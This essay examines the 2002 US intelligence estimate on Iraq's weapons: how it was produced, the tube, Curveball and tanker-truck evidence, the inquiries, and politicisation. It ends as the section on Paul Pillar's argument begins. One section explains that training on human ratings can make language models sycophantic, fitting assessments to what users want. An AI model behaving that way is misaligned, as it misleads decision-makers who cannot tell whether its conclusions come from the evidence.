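# The Iraq weapons intelligence failure, analytic tradecraft standards and AI-written assessments

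## What was said about Iraq's weapons in 2002, and how is such an assessment made?

On 1 October 2002, US intelligence agencies completed a classified paper, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Congress voted later that month to authorise war, and a US-led coalition invaded Iraq in March 2003. Investigators then spent more than a year looking for the weapons and found only a small number of old, abandoned chemical munitions. The WMD Commission, in its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons.

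The 2002 paper was a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the most authoritative joint assessment that US intelligence agencies produce. An assessment is a written judgment about what is true or likely, drawn from incomplete evidence for someone who must make a decision. Intelligence officers call that person, usually an official or a military commander, the consumer. After the Iraq failure, the US government wrote down standards for analytic tradecraft, the working methods by which analysts weigh sources, reason and report. It is an open question whether the same standards can govern AI systems, since they can draft an assessment in minutes and tend to give the conclusions their users seem to want.

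### From the source to the reader

The information in an assessment comes from collectors. Some run human sources, while others intercept communications, study satellite images or take technical measurements of weapons and materials. A collector writes a report on each item, including a description of the source, and sends it to analysts. At this stage the collector controls the wording, including how reliable the source sounds.

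The agency that handles a source is largely responsible for checking it. Analysts rarely meet the source and depend on the description that comes with the report, so they can't easily see when that check has failed. The WMD Commission, in the Iraq chapter of its report, *Case Study*, found that the agencies had no uniform rule for recalling a report once its source turned out to be a fabricator. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, had distributed reporting from one such source. The 2002 estimate included that information even though officials already knew the source was a fabricator.

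Analysts begin with a daily reading file, which software compiles by searching the agencies' databases for new reports on their subject. One analyst, or a few together, then turns months of these reports into a draft. The drafter has more freedom than anyone later in the process, because the drafter chooses which reports matter and how firmly to word the conclusion. A manager then edits and approves the paper, often without having read the underlying reports. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), officials at the CIA's school for analysts told the committee's staff that managers look closely at a newcomer's draft but often edit a senior analyst's paper without reviewing its substance. If no other agency sees the paper, one analyst's view can reach the president before anyone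 of equal expertise has checked it. The committee found that this had happened a number of times.

An NIE involves more people. Executive branch officials, members of Congress and military commanders can request one. The National Intelligence Council, which manages the estimates, first writes terms of reference that set the questions, and one of its national intelligence officers takes charge of the paper. Specialists from each agency comment on the draft and then meet to debate it. An agency that still disagrees can record its dissent in a footnote. The draft then normally goes to other intelligence experts and a panel of outsiders, and the estimate summarises their views.

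In 2002, estimates went last to a board of senior agency representatives under the Director of Central Intelligence, who then led both the CIA and the wider intelligence community. The board typically approved an estimate the day it received it. Sherman Kent, who chaired the council's predecessor from 1952 to 1967, described the findings as the director's own. The agency heads could try to persuade the director and could dissent in footnotes, but they could not outvote him.

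The text changes again on its way to the consumer. An estimate opens with a summary called the key judgments, and many readers stop there, an analyst at the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) told the committee's staff. The president also received intelligence on Iraq in short daily articles with headlines, a format that the WMD Commission thought left little room to express doubt. One week before Congress voted on the use of force, the CIA released an unclassified version of the estimate for the public and for the congressional debate. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) compared this version with the parts of the classified text that the government later released, found striking differences, and concluded that the intelligence community had itself misrepresented its intelligence. Consumers do not edit any of these texts, but they do choose the question, and analysts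 usually know what policy the answer will serve.

### Three weeks in September

The estimate on Iraq went through this process unusually fast. National intelligence officers told the Senate committee that they would ideally have about three months for an NIE. Senator Richard Durbin asked for this one in a letter of 9 September 2002, when the debate on war was already under way, and three more senators wrote within days. The officer in charge had instructions to begin by the morning of 12 September. That officer and three colleagues put together a draft, starting from language in existing papers, and sent it to the agencies on 23 September. The analysts met only once, for a full day on 25 September, and had a revised draft the next day. The board approved the estimate on 1 October.

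Nobody sent the draft to peer reviewers or outside experts. The council's vice chairman told the committee that outsiders would have been "an amen chorus", because nobody held a different view. He was guessing, since the council had not asked them. His claim also seems at odds with the disagreement inside the government, where INR and the Department of Energy were disputing the main piece of nuclear evidence, a set of aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy.

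The committee collected several analysts' regrets in a chapter on *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*. A CIA biological weapons analyst said that the flat statement that Baghdad "has" chemical and biological weapons should have begun with "we assess that". A CIA nuclear analyst wished for a caveat on the claim that Iraq was vigorously pursuing uranium from Africa. An Energy Department analyst said that much good scientific debate had not taken place. But most of them thought that their basic judgments would have survived a longer process, and the committee agreed that the lack of time had not caused the fundamental flaws. Haste may explain some missing caveats, but it doesn't explain beliefs that the analysts had held and published well before September.

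### The judgments and the outcomes

The White House declassified the key judgments in July 2003. The Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reproduces them, with the agencies' confidence levels for some of them. The outcomes come from the Iraq Survey Group, a team that the US Secretary of Defense and the Director of Central Intelligence commissioned after the invasion. Charles Duelfer, after whom the group's final report is commonly named, writes in *Finding the Truth* that it worked from May 2003 to September 2004. The group's published findings open with a chapter called *Regime Strategic Intent* and are based on documents, site visits and interviews with captured officials.

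| Subject | What the agencies judged in October 2002 | Stated confidence | What the Iraq Survey Group found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Most agencies: Iraq is rebuilding its programme. It has no weapon yet but is likely to have one by 2007 to 2009. | Moderate | Saddam Hussein ended the programme in 1991. Iraq made no concerted effort to restart it, and its ability to do so decayed. |
| Chemical | Iraq has chemical weapons and has renewed production of mustard gas and nerve agents. It probably holds 100 to 500 metric tons of agent. | High for possession; no level listed for the size of the stockpile | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991. There were no credible signs of later production. |
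| Biological | Iraq has biological weapons and mobile factories for making them. Most parts of the programme are larger and more advanced than before the 1991 Gulf War. | High for possession; no level listed for the mobile factories | Iraq appears to have destroyed its weapons in 1991 and 1992, and abandoned the programme around the end of 1995. There was no evidence of mobile factories. |
| Missiles | Iraq is deploying missiles that exceed the UN's 150 km limit, and retains up to a few dozen Scud-type missiles. | High for possession of banned missiles; no level listed for the Scuds | Iraq had missiles that broke the limit. There was no evidence that it had kept any Scuds. |
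| Drones | Iraq is developing an unmanned aircraft "probably intended to deliver biological warfare agent". | None listed | Iraq was developing small drones for reconnaissance and electronic warfare. There was no evidence of a biological role. |

The drone findings in the last row are as the *Case Study* reports them. Only the judgment about missile range clearly held up.

A table makes the confidence levels look clearer than they were. The agencies had moderate confidence in the nuclear timetable, and the *Case Study* treats the whole judgment about rebuilding the programme as moderate. Yet the first item on the high-confidence list is that Iraq was continuing, and in some areas expanding, its "chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programs", so a hurried reader could come away with either level for the nuclear question. The agencies also declared high confidence that they were not detecting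 portions of the programmes, so they were treating gaps in the evidence as a sign that Iraq had more than they could see. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence complained that they did not explain the other possibility, that the programmes were dormant.

The text also contained plainer warnings. The agencies admitted to having "little specific information" on the chemical stockpile in the same sentence where they estimated it at up to 500 tons. INR wrote that the evidence did not add up to a compelling case for a comprehensive nuclear weapons effort, and it declined to predict when Iraq might have a bomb. The Energy Department accepted that Iraq was rebuilding the programme but thought the tubes were probably not part of it. The head of Air Force intelligence thought the new drone was mainly for reconnaissance. On these points the dissenters were closer to the truth than the majority,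 although INR too believed that Saddam Hussein still wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to acquire the means. But dissents are easy to overlook. Peter King (2003), in *Key Judgments*, put the declassified text into the Congressional Record as proof of the agencies' "consensus view" that Iraq was trying to rebuild its nuclear capacity, even though the same document included INR's objection.

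The Survey Group concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted to recreate Iraq's capability to make weapons of mass destruction once UN sanctions ended, though he had no written plan for doing so. It also concluded that by 2003 Iraq could probably have made large quantities of mustard gas within three to six months. So the agencies were more accurate about his ambitions than about what he possessed. The group could not examine all of Iraq's vast stock of conventional munitions, it lacked proof that Iraq had destroyed every biological weapon, and many of its witnesses feared prosecution. It may therefore have missed scattered remnants from before 1991, but it is unlikely to have missed active programmes of the kind the agencies had described.

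### The inquiries

Four official inquiries, two American and two British, examined this record, and they differed in what they were allowed to examine. The Senate committee's 2004 report covers the quality of the intelligence, whether the judgments were reasonable and whether analysts were pressured. The White House refused the committee access to the president's daily briefs. The committee postponed a second phase, on how the administration had used the intelligence, until after the 2004 presidential election. Democrats objected to the delay (PBS, 2004). The second phase led to a 2008 report on whether officials' public statements had matched the intelligence available to them.

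The WMD Commission (also called Silberman-Robb, after its two chairmen) could see every document the agencies had used and look beyond Iraq to cases such as Libya and al-Qaeda. It did not examine what policymakers did with the intelligence, as the Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence* notes. In Britain, Lord Butler's 2004 review examined the intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, including its accuracy on Iraq and how the government used it. Sir John Chilcot's inquiry, which reported in 2016, had by far the widest remit. It covered British policy on Iraq from 2001 to 2009, including the decision to go to war, the conduct of the war and its aftermath.

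The inquiries did not all examine the same thing. In 2004 the Senate committee assessed whether the estimate was supported by the reports behind it, not whether it was accurate, and its staff tried to disregard what searchers had found since the invasion. The committee wrote that an analyst can do meticulous work and be completely wrong, or do careless work and be right. It found that the reports on chemical and biological weapons could support a judgment that Iraq *might* have kept some of its old stocks, but did not justify the word "has". The WMD Commission similarly concluded that analysts could hardly have judged that Iraq had nothing, but that they should have been less wrong and more candid about how little they knew.

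### Language models and sycophancy

A language model is an AI system that produces text. Developers first train it on a very large collection of writing. The model predicts the next fragment of a passage, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual fragment and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual fragment slightly more likely. After a vast number of repetitions, the model can continue almost any kind of document, including an intelligence assessment. Developers then shape how it answers requests. In the best-known method, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the language model until its answers score well with the second model. Many developers now also use ratings from other AI systems and exercises whose answers a computer can check.

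Ratings capture what people prefer, which is not always what is true. A rater who cannot check a claim may well favour an answer that sounds assured or that agrees with what the rater already thinks. If enough raters do so, training will strengthen the model's tendency to agree along with its helpfulness. The result is sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to fit its answers to what the user believes or wants. Suppose that one official asks a model what a certain factory produces, and another, with the same file of reports, asks it to confirm that the factory produces nerve agent. If the second official gets a firmer finding of nerve agent, the difference comes from the wording of the request, since the evidence is the same.

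Intelligence officers have long worried about a human version of this, which they call politicisation. Analysts bend their analysis toward a consumer's preferences, either because they are ordered to or because they anticipate what the consumer wants. The comparison is imperfect because analysts have careers, colleagues and convictions of their own, and the WMD Commission concluded that the Iraq analysts believed what they told the president. Analysts can also share their readers' expectations without wanting to please them. But the consumer faces much the same difficulty whether a person or an AI wrote the report. If it is fluent and confident and roughly matches what the reader expected, the reader cannot tell from the text alone whether its conclusions came from the evidence or from that expectation.

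## How did weak evidence become firm judgments?

In December 2000 the US agencies wrote that Iraq did not appear to have taken major steps toward rebuilding its nuclear programme. Through 2001 they saw no evidence that it had restarted large-scale production of chemical weapons, and they had earlier judged only that it *could* have biological ones. By October 2002 most of the agencies had dropped all three reservations, although they had received little new information. The commission's *Case Study* traces each change largely to one item: the nuclear one to a purchase of aluminium tubes, the chemical one to tanker trucks in satellite photographs, and the biological one to an Iraqi informant.

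### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001, intelligence reports indicated that Iraq was trying to buy a large quantity of aluminium tubes abroad. The tubes were made of an unusually strong alloy, 7075-T6, and were 81 mm in diameter and about 900 mm long, with walls 3.3 mm thick. US analysts got samples after authorities overseas seized a shipment.

Strong, light tubes can serve as rotors in gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. The heavier atoms move toward the rotor's wall, and the lighter ones that a bomb needs collect nearer the centre. But such tubes also make good casings for small rockets. Iraq already had such a rocket, the Nasser 81, probably copied from an Italian air-to-ground rocket called the Medusa. The Nasser 81's casing had the same alloy, diameter and wall thickness as the new tubes. Iraq had declared the rocket in 1996 to the International Atomic Energy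 Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, and inspectors that year found more than 66,000 such tubes in the country.

The CIA decided early that the tubes were for centrifuges. On 14 June 2001 it wrote that their dimensions matched the Zippe centrifuge, a published design from the 1950s. Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* calls this "transparent nonsense" and cites the Senate committee's finding that the tubes matched none of Zippe's designs. Seven weeks later the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) noted that Zippe's rotor had a wall of 2.8 mm, which it considered similar to that of the tubes. The CIA also pointed to the Beams centrifuge, a thick-walled design that Iraq had worked on before 1991. The Energy Department replied that this resemblance was irrelevant because Beams had never got his machine past the pilot stage. It expected Iraq to return to the better design that German engineers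 had helped it with before the Gulf War. The CIA gave a reasonable but limited answer, that Iraq would build what it could and had managed only aluminium rotors without extensive foreign help.

The CIA asked Oak Ridge, an Energy Department laboratory, whether tubes this narrow could enrich uranium. According to the *Case Study*, the laboratory found that they could, but poorly. Iraq's pre-war prototype, which had carbon-fibre rotors, had four to five times the capacity of a machine using these tubes. With the aluminium tubes, Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 machines to make enough uranium for one bomb a year. It was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 machines, and the Energy Department noted that no country pursuing a bomb in this way had ever run so many.

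A CIA contractor tested the tubes' strength by spinning one to 60,000 revolutions per minute. The agencies reported this in the NIE as a rough indication that the tubes were suitable. In January 2003 contractors tried higher speeds, and their first results suggested that the tubes were too weak. The CIA objected that the contractors had not separated tube failures from equipment failures. The contractors then issued a "correction", which the CIA took to show that the tubes could withstand 90,000 revolutions per minute, but the Energy Department was not persuaded. Even an undisputed success would have settled little, because every agency already agreed that Iraq *could* use the tubes in centrifuges. They disagreed about what Iraq wanted them for, and that depended on how well the tubes suited a rocket.

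The CIA relied on the National Ground Intelligence Center, the US Army's specialists in conventional weapons, for expertise on rockets. In September 2002 the centre judged it "highly unlikely" that the tubes were rocket casings, because it thought the walls were too thick and the tolerances (the permitted deviations from the specified dimensions) too tight. Its two main rocket analysts later told the commission that they had not known the dimensions of the Nasser 81. The centre also did not know the tolerances for the Nasser, the Medusa or comparable American rockets. The Energy Department had published the Nasser's dimensions in a report in August 2001, but the analysts said they never received it. A CIA officer suggested tracking down the Medusa's specifications, but the agency refused in early September 2002, on the grounds that it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges.

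The tubes' tolerances seemed too strict for a cheap rocket, and the CIA and DIA read them as a sign of nuclear use. But the Energy Department pointed out that they were looser than those Iraq had used for centrifuges before, and that Iraq would have had to rework the tubes substantially to make rotors from them, which would have wasted the precision. It suspected that inexperienced engineers had over-specified a copied design. Iraqis later gave the Iraq Survey Group a similar account, saying that engineers had tightened the specifications in the hope of fixing the rocket's inaccuracy. The group also found that Iraq had accepted lower-quality local tubes for the same rocket, which this account does not fully explain.

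Other clues were easier to interpret. The agencies cited the "high" price, up to $17.50 a tube, as a sign that the purchase was important, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for tubes without the tight tolerances. The Washington Post (2003) reported two months before the invasion that an inscription on the tubes included the word "rocket".

In the NIE, most agencies called the tubes "compelling evidence" of a revived nuclear programme. The Energy Department disagreed about the tubes but agreed that the programme had been revived, because it thought other signs were enough: attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, the regrouping of nuclear scientists, activity at suspect sites and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. The CIA and DIA said they would not have reached that judgment without the tubes. The majority therefore included agencies that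 rejected each other's reasons, and a reader who accepted the Energy Department's view of the tubes and the CIA's view of the other signs would not have had enough evidence for the judgment.

The other signs were also weaker than they looked. Reports linked the magnets to Iraq's missile programme, and the uranium story came from forged documents. One document gave the date of a meeting as "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that day was a Friday. The US embassy in Rome received copies in October 2002, days after the estimate appeared, but the CIA did not examine them critically until the IAEA was exposing them as forgeries in early 2003.

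### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

The biological judgment depended on an Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, who was seeking asylum abroad. He claimed that Iraq had mobile factories for germ weapons, that one had started work as early as 1997, and that he had been present at a 1998 accident that killed 12 workers. The foreign intelligence service that handled him would not let Americans question him. It passed its debriefings to the Defense HUMINT Service, the DIA's branch for human sources, which distributed almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. Defense HUMINT officials regarded their own service as a "conduit" and believed that analysts were responsible for deciding whether he was credible.

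Analysts could judge only whether his story was consistent and technically possible, and it mostly was. US contractors confirmed that the factory design would work, and satellite images showed some of the buildings he described. A CIA operations officer later objected that this proved only that he had been there. The *Case Study* records that warnings were accumulating in the meantime.

| When | Who raised the doubt | Reason | Who learned of it |
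|---|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | A Defense Department officer on loan to the CIA, who met him | He seemed hungover, and spoke excellent English although his handlers had said he spoke none | CIA biological weapons analysts, informally |
| Early 2001 | The foreign service handling him | He was "out of control" and it could not find him | CIA analysts, but none at other agencies |
| 2001 | Two foreign services | Images showed a wall across the route that his trailers supposedly took | Analysts, who set it aside |
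| April 2002 | Another foreign service | He was inconsistent and behaved like a fabricator, though much of his reporting seemed true | CIA analysts |
| Autumn 2002 | A representative of the handling service, over lunch with a CIA division chief | He had had a breakdown and might be inventing his story | Three CIA offices, according to the division chief |
| December 2002 | A CIA group chief who worked under the division chief | Nobody had vetted him, and his reporting declined once he had secured residence | A CIA analyst and an assistant to the agency's deputy director |
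| January 2003 | The CIA's station in the country concerned | Nobody had been able to verify his information | CIA headquarters |

The group chief argued her case at a heated meeting on 19 December 2002. The CIA's biological weapons analyst answered that Curveball's reports were detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. The deputy director's assistant, who had called the meeting, sided with the analyst, whom he regarded as the "master" of the case. In a memorandum the next day, he wrote that an "exhaustive review" had found Curveball credible, and mentioned further down that the handling service might be losing faith in Curveball.

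The division chief said he warned the deputy director, John McLaughlin, and the director, George Tenet, shortly before Secretary of State Colin Powell addressed the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. McLaughlin said he did not remember a warning, and Tenet denied receiving one. Nobody warned Powell, who presented the claim about mobile factories to the council.

Most analysts outside the CIA did not know about the doubts over Curveball, and the officers who had them did not know how much depended on him. The division chief thought at first that his lunchtime news was "no big deal", because he assumed there were other sources. There were three others, each with one report. One was the known fabricator whose report the DIA had failed to withdraw, and another took back his story after the war. Yet the agencies attributed the judgment in the NIE to "multiple sensitive sources". Iraq's civilian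 laboratories and the gaps in its declarations to the UN also contributed to the judgment, but the mobile factories were the main reason the wording changed from "could have" to "has". The deputy director's assistant thought that without Curveball the agencies had one other human source "but not much more".

After the invasion, investigators learned that Curveball's employer had fired him in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began. Travel records showed he was abroad at the time of the supposed accident. When CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall, and the agency withdrew his reporting that May. Vetting might have exposed him sooner. But the commission observed that, even without any particular reason to doubt him, it was questionable to base so broad a judgment on one person whom the agencies could not interview.

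### An assumption formed after 1991

The agencies had a strong reason to expect the worst. They had twice underestimated Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes, and their analysts did not want to do so again. In November 1990 the agencies thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, but after the Gulf War they discovered a much larger nuclear programme than any intelligence service had suspected. Before the war they had also estimated that Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agent, and after 1995 Iraq admitted to 30,165 litres.

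When the agencies' joint committee on atomic energy wrote a paper on Iraq in October 1997, it had no firm evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. It thought Iraq would need five to seven years to produce the material for a bomb, but six years had passed since the war, and it could not be certain whether that period was still to come. This caution was fair, but it meant that the possible threat grew each year without any new evidence. When UN inspectors left Iraq in 1998, analysts expected it to use the opportunity, and that expectation became what the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence called "a hypothesis in search of evidence".

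The assumption also shaped the evidence the agencies gathered. Collectors had instructions to find out where Iraq kept its weapons and how many it was making, but not whether it had any. Officers tended to assume that sources who denied the programmes were lying or ignorant. One source, who may have come closer to the truth than anyone else, said that Iraq would never admit to having no such weapons because the admission would be suicidal in the Middle East. In 12 years the agencies produced no paper on the possibility that Saddam Hussein had destroyed his stocks. The CIA's nuclear analysts told the commission that only a reliable, very well-placed source could have convinced them that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme.

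The commission did not think the original hypothesis unreasonable. That seems right, since Iraq's government had built such weapons, used them and lied about them. But analysts counted their suspicion twice. It gave them a high starting estimate, and then it led them to read ambiguous items as confirmation, which raised the estimate further. The tubes were evidence of a nuclear programme only to the extent that they suited centrifuges better than rockets. They did not, but analysts who already believed in the programme would have found this hard to notice.

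### Layering

The chemical judgment was weak for a different reason, because each inference depended on the one before it. From the spring of 2002, analysts saw tanker trucks at Iraqi ammunition depots in satellite images. Iraq had regularly used trucks of this type to move chemical weapons in the late 1980s and during the Gulf War, so analysts inferred that it was doing so again. They inferred from the number of shipments that the weapons were already with the army. They then reasoned that Iraq must have added to its stocks in the past year, and so must have restarted production. The agencies stated these last two conclusions in the NIE, writing that Iraq had restarted production and had added "much" of its stockpile in the last year.

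The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence calls this layering: building an assessment mainly on earlier judgments, without substantial new reporting. The committee considers it a legitimate method as long as analysts carry the doubts forward. Simple arithmetic shows what happens when they don't. Suppose that a conclusion requires three assumptions, that each has an 80% chance of being true, and that they are independent of one another. The chance that all three are true is

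0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

or about 51%. An analyst who treats the first two as settled will report the conclusion as 80% likely, when the chain supports little better than a coin toss.

Real assumptions are seldom independent. If the three always stand or fall together, the chance that all of them hold stays at 80%, and if no two ever fail together, it drops to 40%. A conclusion can also be true for reasons outside the chain. Iraq might have been making nerve agent whatever the trucks were carrying. If analysts thought that 40% likely even when the chain failed, the total would be 0.512 + (0.488 × 0.4), or about 71%. The additional 20 points would come from their general beliefs about Iraq, not from the photographs. Consumers who read that satellite images show renewed production need to know how much of the judgment rests on the images and how much on those beliefs.

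Almost everything in this case depended on the first step, which was wrong. After the war, imagery analysts re-examined one of the most suspicious sites with help from its former commanders and concluded that the trucks had been doing ordinary maintenance and supply work. According to the *Case Study*, analysts should have considered from the start that such trucks might be for water or firefighting. The apparent surge in activity may also have been partly a result of increased satellite coverage. The United States more than doubled its coverage of suspected weapons sites between 2001 and 2002, with a major expansion in March 2002, the month analysts began to see more trucks. At depots not regularly photographed before, they had no earlier level of activity for comparison, and many of them did not know that the coverage had changed.

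The estimate of the stockpile's size had a similar history. In 1999 the agencies estimated that Iraq had between 10 and 100 metric tons of chemical agent, mostly because Iraq's accounts to the UN did not add up. In 2002 they raised the estimate to between 100 and 500 tons, but readers of the NIE could not see that it still rested largely on gaps in Iraq's bookkeeping.

Analysts also layered judgments about one kind of weapon on judgments about another. One senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" toward the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. Curveball's invented reports about germ weapons changed their minds, because they thought a country hiding germ weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. A reader who saw the two firm judgments side by side could easily have taken each as support for the other.

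### Missing evidence as concealment

Iraq had deceived inspectors, so analysts had to allow for deception. But they often went further and treated contrary evidence as a sign of it. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, the Army's specialists called this "a poorly disguised cover story". When images showed a wall where Curveball's trailers were supposed to pass, analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to fool the satellites. The *Case Study* quotes the clearest example, from a CIA memorandum to a senior policymaker about the mobile factories: "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden." UNSCOM was the UN inspection body that worked in Iraq until 1998. Many analysts also discounted the findings of the inspectors who returned in November 2002.

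An empty search may be only weak evidence against the thing the searchers failed to find, but it can't be evidence for it. Suppose analysts think a hidden factory is 80% likely, and Iraq hides things so well that a search would miss a real factory nine times out of ten. An empty search should lower their estimate only slightly, to 78%. Ten independent empty searches should lower it to about 58%. Real searches are not fully independent, since the same trick may defeat all of them, so the drop would be smaller. But however skilful the concealment, an empty search is at least as likely when there is no factory as when there is one, so the estimate should stay the same or fall, not rise.

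The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence called the beliefs that Iraq had the weapons and that it was hiding them a "self-reinforcing premise". Its staff found reports that Iraq was hiding some activity, but the reports did not make clear what or why. Iraq regularly used front companies to buy goods for innocent purposes, although analysts argued that it would not. It did so because the UN often refused permission for ordinary goods that also had weapons uses, UN procedures were slow, and secret deals let Iraqi officials take a share of the money.

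### Caveats lost on the way to the reader

Some of the doubts appeared in the analysts' own papers but later disappeared. In December 2000 the agencies attributed Curveball's claims to "credible reporting from a single source" and cautioned that they could not confirm whether Iraq had produced biological agents. By October 2001 CIA analysts judged that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three such agents. In September 2002 Tenet told senators that "we know" Iraq had developed mobile production. The source was essentially the same throughout. Even the word "credible" was misleading, because the analysts apparently meant only that Curveball's descriptions were technically plausible, while an ordinary reader would have thought they trusted him.

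The NIE's nuclear section has further examples. The agencies reported that Saddam Hussein was "personally interested" in the tubes, based on a single report from a foreign service. Two CIA officers who had been at the relevant meeting disagreed about what they had heard. Perhaps the most important caveat in the document is the agencies' admission that they knew even less about Iraq's nuclear programme than they had before the Gulf War, but it appears on page 13, after two statements that Iraq was rebuilding the programme. Analysts had also leaned toward the worst case because American troops might soon face Iraq's weapons, but they did not tell the reader. The CIA had been more open in an earlier paper on possible links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, where it explained that it was deliberately reading the evidence aggressively.

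Daily briefs made the problem worse. The WMD Commission wrote in its letter to the president that the briefs had overstated the case, partly through "repetition of questionable data". The *Case Study* explains how repetition could mislead. CIA reports usually did not show whether several of them came from the same person, so a series of articles based on one source could look like independent confirmation. If one official asked a follow-up question, the answer might go to every reader as another article, which made the subject seem even more important. Officials who had read such articles for months before the NIE arrived may well have taken its confidence levels to be higher than the agencies intended.

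Spoken doubts weakened in much the same way. The commission found that criticism of Curveball became less pointed when officers put it in writing and as it moved up the CIA. Those who shortened the message may each have had a sensible reason, such as limited space or respect for the specialist's opinion, but the people at the top received a firmer account than the sceptics had given.

### Would better analysis have given a different answer?

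The commission thought that better work would have made the agencies less wrong and more candid. The political scientist Robert Jervis argues that sound methods would have lowered their confidence but probably not reversed their conclusion. One way to test both claims is to set aside the faulty evidence and see how well the rest supports each judgment. The agencies' earlier papers give a rough idea of what they would have said without the faulty evidence.

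Better analysis would have removed much of the conclusion about nuclear weapons. The commission described whether the tubes were for rockets or centrifuges as largely a technical question, whose critical facts were "known or knowable", and thought that an even-handed analysis would have favoured rockets. The CIA and DIA said that without the tubes they would not have judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They would presumably have stayed close to their position of December 2000, when they believed that Iraq wanted a bomb but saw no major steps toward one. That would have been a different conclusion, so Jervis's argument seems too pessimistic in this case.

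His argument is stronger on biological and chemical weapons. In 1999, before Curveball's first report, the agencies thought that Iraq was "probably continuing work to develop and produce" biological agents. On chemical weapons, the commission itself called the belief that Iraq retained some capability "the only sensible conclusion". Without Curveball and the trucks, the agencies would have had no grounds for saying that Iraq "has" biological weapons and had restarted chemical production. They would probably still have suspected, wrongly, that Iraq had hidden stocks.

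Two of the dissenting agencies had access to much of the same evidence, so their views offer a partial check on the majority's judgment. The Energy Department got the most important piece of evidence right but still reached the wrong conclusion. INR's dissent shows that a more cautious nuclear judgment was possible in October 2002 with the information and time available, though even INR did not suggest that Saddam Hussein had given up on nuclear weapons.

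According to Charles Duelfer, only six or seven senior Iraqi officials were likely to have known of the decision to halt the weapons programmes. Saddam Hussein waited until December 2002 to tell his senior commanders that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, and many of them apparently still believed that it had kept some chemical weapons in reserve. The commission accepted that analysts would probably not have reached the truth by considering that Iraq might have no such weapons. Doing so would at least have warned policymakers of the possibility.

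The disagreement between Jervis and the commission therefore depends partly on which conclusion is meant. Better methods would probably not have changed the agencies' belief that Iraq was hiding something, which they had held for a decade. In 2002 they added that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, had biological weapons and was making chemical ones again, but their evidence could not support those claims. In a careful estimate, the agencies might have told Congress that Iraq had probably kept some old chemical stocks and perhaps some biological ones, that there was no reliable evidence of new production, and that the tubes were most likely for rockets.

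## Did policymakers' expectations shape the analysis?

Critics of the Bush administration have made three accusations about the Iraq intelligence. Some say that officials told analysts what to conclude. Others say that officials didn't need to, because analysts could see which answer the White House wanted and leaned toward it. Still others say that officials exaggerated what the analysts gave them or left out the doubts. All three are called politicisation, but each needs its own evidence. The inquiries found almost no sign that officials dictated conclusions, but they did find a good deal of exaggeration. The second accusation is harder to settle, because an analyst who leans toward a welcome answer may not notice doing it.

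### Did officials order conclusions?

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported in 2004 finding no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their judgments on Iraq's weapons. It reached the same conclusion about Vice President Dick Cheney's visits to CIA headquarters, which had aroused much suspicion. The WMD Commission agreed a year later, telling the president that the agencies had not distorted the evidence.

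The committee's Democrats endorsed the rest of the report but not this part. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel*, they saw ample evidence that senior officials had intimidated analysts, while Republicans pointed out that no analyst had complained of pressure. Three of the Democrats cited the CIA's ombudsman, who hears analysts' complaints about bias. He had told the committee that the administration's "hammering" on Iraq was harder than any he had seen in 32 years at the agency.

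Pressing analysts hard is different from ordering them to reach a conclusion, and the commission argued that it need not be improper. It urged the president to question analysts sharply, even if this made them uncomfortable, about what they did not know and what else might be true. That is good advice if officials question the answers they like as hard as the ones they don't. The commission could not say whether officials had done so, because its mandate did not cover policymakers' use of intelligence.

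Cirincione (2005), in *You Can't Handle the Truth*, complained that the commission had apparently questioned no senior official outside the agencies. The commission also did not discuss the claims of a CIA employee who had sued the agency, alleging that his superiors told him to falsify his reporting and removed him when he refused. Cirincione acknowledged that such claims might be wrong. Even if this one was right, the alleged orders came from inside the CIA, not from the White House.

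His better argument is that the same managers, using the same methods, had produced more cautious estimates between 1998 and 2001, so poor management cannot by itself explain the sharp shift in 2002. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) concludes more carefully that the shift "suggests, but does not prove" that policymakers' views had begun to influence the agencies unduly.

But part of the leap came before the administration began its public case for war in August 2002. The CIA's firm views on the tubes and on biological weapons both date from 2001. Some officials had long wanted to remove Saddam Hussein, but it is hard to see how they could have produced the CIA's reading of the tubes in their first months in office. Politics is more likely to have influenced what hardened during 2002, which was the claim that Iraq was making chemical weapons again and the unqualified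 wording of the NIE.

### Did analysts anticipate what officials wanted?

Paul Pillar, the national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia from 2000 to 2005, made the best-known case that policymakers' expectations shaped the analysis. He set it out in *Foreign Affairs* in 2006 and at greater length in *Intelligence and U.S. Foreign Policy* (2011).

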